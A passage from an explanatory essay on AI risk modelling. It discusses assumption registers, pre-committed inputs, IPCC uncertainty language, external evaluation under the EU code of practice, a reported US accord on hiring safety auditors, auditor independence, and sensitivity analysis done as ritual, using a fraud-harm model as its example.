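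A register of assumptions takes less work than a second team. It lists the evidence behind each input, how confident the analyst is in it, and what news should prompt a revision. For the 2.3%, the analyst might record the three colleagues, the date and the AI models they had in mind, and require a new estimate whenever a much more capable model comes out. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants mostly preferred such triggers to a fixed timetable. A register would have helped readers of SaferAI's cybercrime report, whose "state of the art" setting described the AI of October 2025.

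Openness about a model's assumptions can also lead people to reject it. Saltelli and colleagues mention a study that listed 30 calculation steps and assumptions behind an estimate of the cost of a large nuclear accident. After seeing the list, many stakeholders rejected the model as a policy tool.

Analysts can also write down their method before they see any results. If the fraud analyst has three defensible values for each of three inputs, there are 27 defensible totals, and it is easy to prefer the one that suits the client. Committing to the values for the headline figure in a dated plan prevents this. Such a plan would have made the later AI Futures Project forecasts more convincing, since Lifland had seen results from the uplift model before he chose his inputs. The planned values can still be bad choices, so it may be better to calculate all 27 totals and publish the spread.

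### Words with fixed meanings

The IPCC's guidance gives its authors one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Sherman Kent's table defined only likelihood words.

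On these scales, the fraud analyst could write that the yearly harm is very likely to be between $0.3 million and $61 million, with low confidence. "Low confidence" means that the 90% itself rests on weak evidence, and that a better model might give quite a different range, which needn't be narrower. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Models Are Wrong* notes that the IPCC's ranges have widened as its models have included more processes.

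The likelihood scale is less useful for AI catastrophes because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction and a chance of one in a billion. A panel on AI risk would need several more terms for probabilities below 1%, and would have to show that its members could tell them apart.

### Outside reviewers in late 2026

AI developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to some outside review. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the terms. Qualified independent evaluators must assess a model for systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators despite reasonable efforts. The company must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its reasoning and a version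 with the fewest safeguards.

This access covers the AI model, not the risk model. Evaluators who measure how well an AI helps fraudsters could improve the estimate of the chance of success, which is the most valuable input to improve. But someone still has to convert the test result into a real-world success rate, and the summary describes no role for evaluators in checking that conversion, the number of attempts or the formula. The code calls for risk modelling under a separate measure and lets companies express the result in words, so there may be no number to check.

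Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The deadline is part of an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has no penalty for missing the date.

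According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the auditors' task is to "monitor model safety". That could include checking the assumptions behind a risk estimate, but nothing announced so far requires it. The companies have until the end of January 2027 to agree on minimum standards for their internal controls. Those standards could give auditors the right to see a company's risk models, rerun them with other inputs and publish the range of results.

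*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would go further. Regulators would require developers to model their risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Regulators would also have to specify whether a limit applies to the median, the mean or the probability of exceeding a given amount of harm. Otherwise the company could choose. If the limit were $10 million a year, for example, the fraud model's median of $4.37 million would pass and its mean of about $15 million would fail. The model also gives about a 30% chance that the harm exceeds the limit.

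Auditors may also lack independence, because the companies in the US accord will choose and pay them. Jackson and colleagues argue that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it, and they suggest assigning auditors at random. They also report a shortage of people who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so a strict rule against doing both might leave few candidates.

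### When review becomes a ritual

A company could do all of this badly and still meet every formal requirement. The fraud analyst could vary each input in turn, print the fourth column of the table under the heading "sensitivity analysis", and leave the $4.37 million figure in the summary. Michael Power made the same complaint about auditing.

There is good evidence that researchers often do sensitivity analysis poorly. In the journal version of their review, Saltelli and colleagues found that 42% of the highly cited papers with a sensitivity analysis they examined did not properly explore the range of their inputs. Lo Piano and colleagues found that most sensitivity analyses in economic studies of nutrition and public health also fell short, varying only one input at a time.

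Some false precision comes from habit or poor training in statistics. But a proper analysis can also produce a range so wide that the client no longer wants the result. A company that has paid for a model of its own risks would rather publish "$4.37 million" than "between $0.3 million and $61 million", and an auditor who depends on that company for future work has little reason to insist on the range.

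Evidence about academic papers doesn't show how outside audits of AI companies will turn out, and those audits have barely begun. The Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study had consequences, but the regulator had put critics of the study on the panel and published the panel's findings. An AI auditor who reports privately to the company would have much less influence.

People can also use review to delay regulation. When the White House proposed stricter standards for US agencies' risk assessments in 2006, one critic called it an attempt to bog down regulation "in the name of transparency", Saltelli and colleagues recall. A company that wants to avoid a rule can demand the pedigree of every number behind it. Regulators can limit this by asking first which inputs would change the decision. In the fraud model, a dispute about the police records could last for months and barely change the result,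 and the 2.3% would still be a guess by three people.
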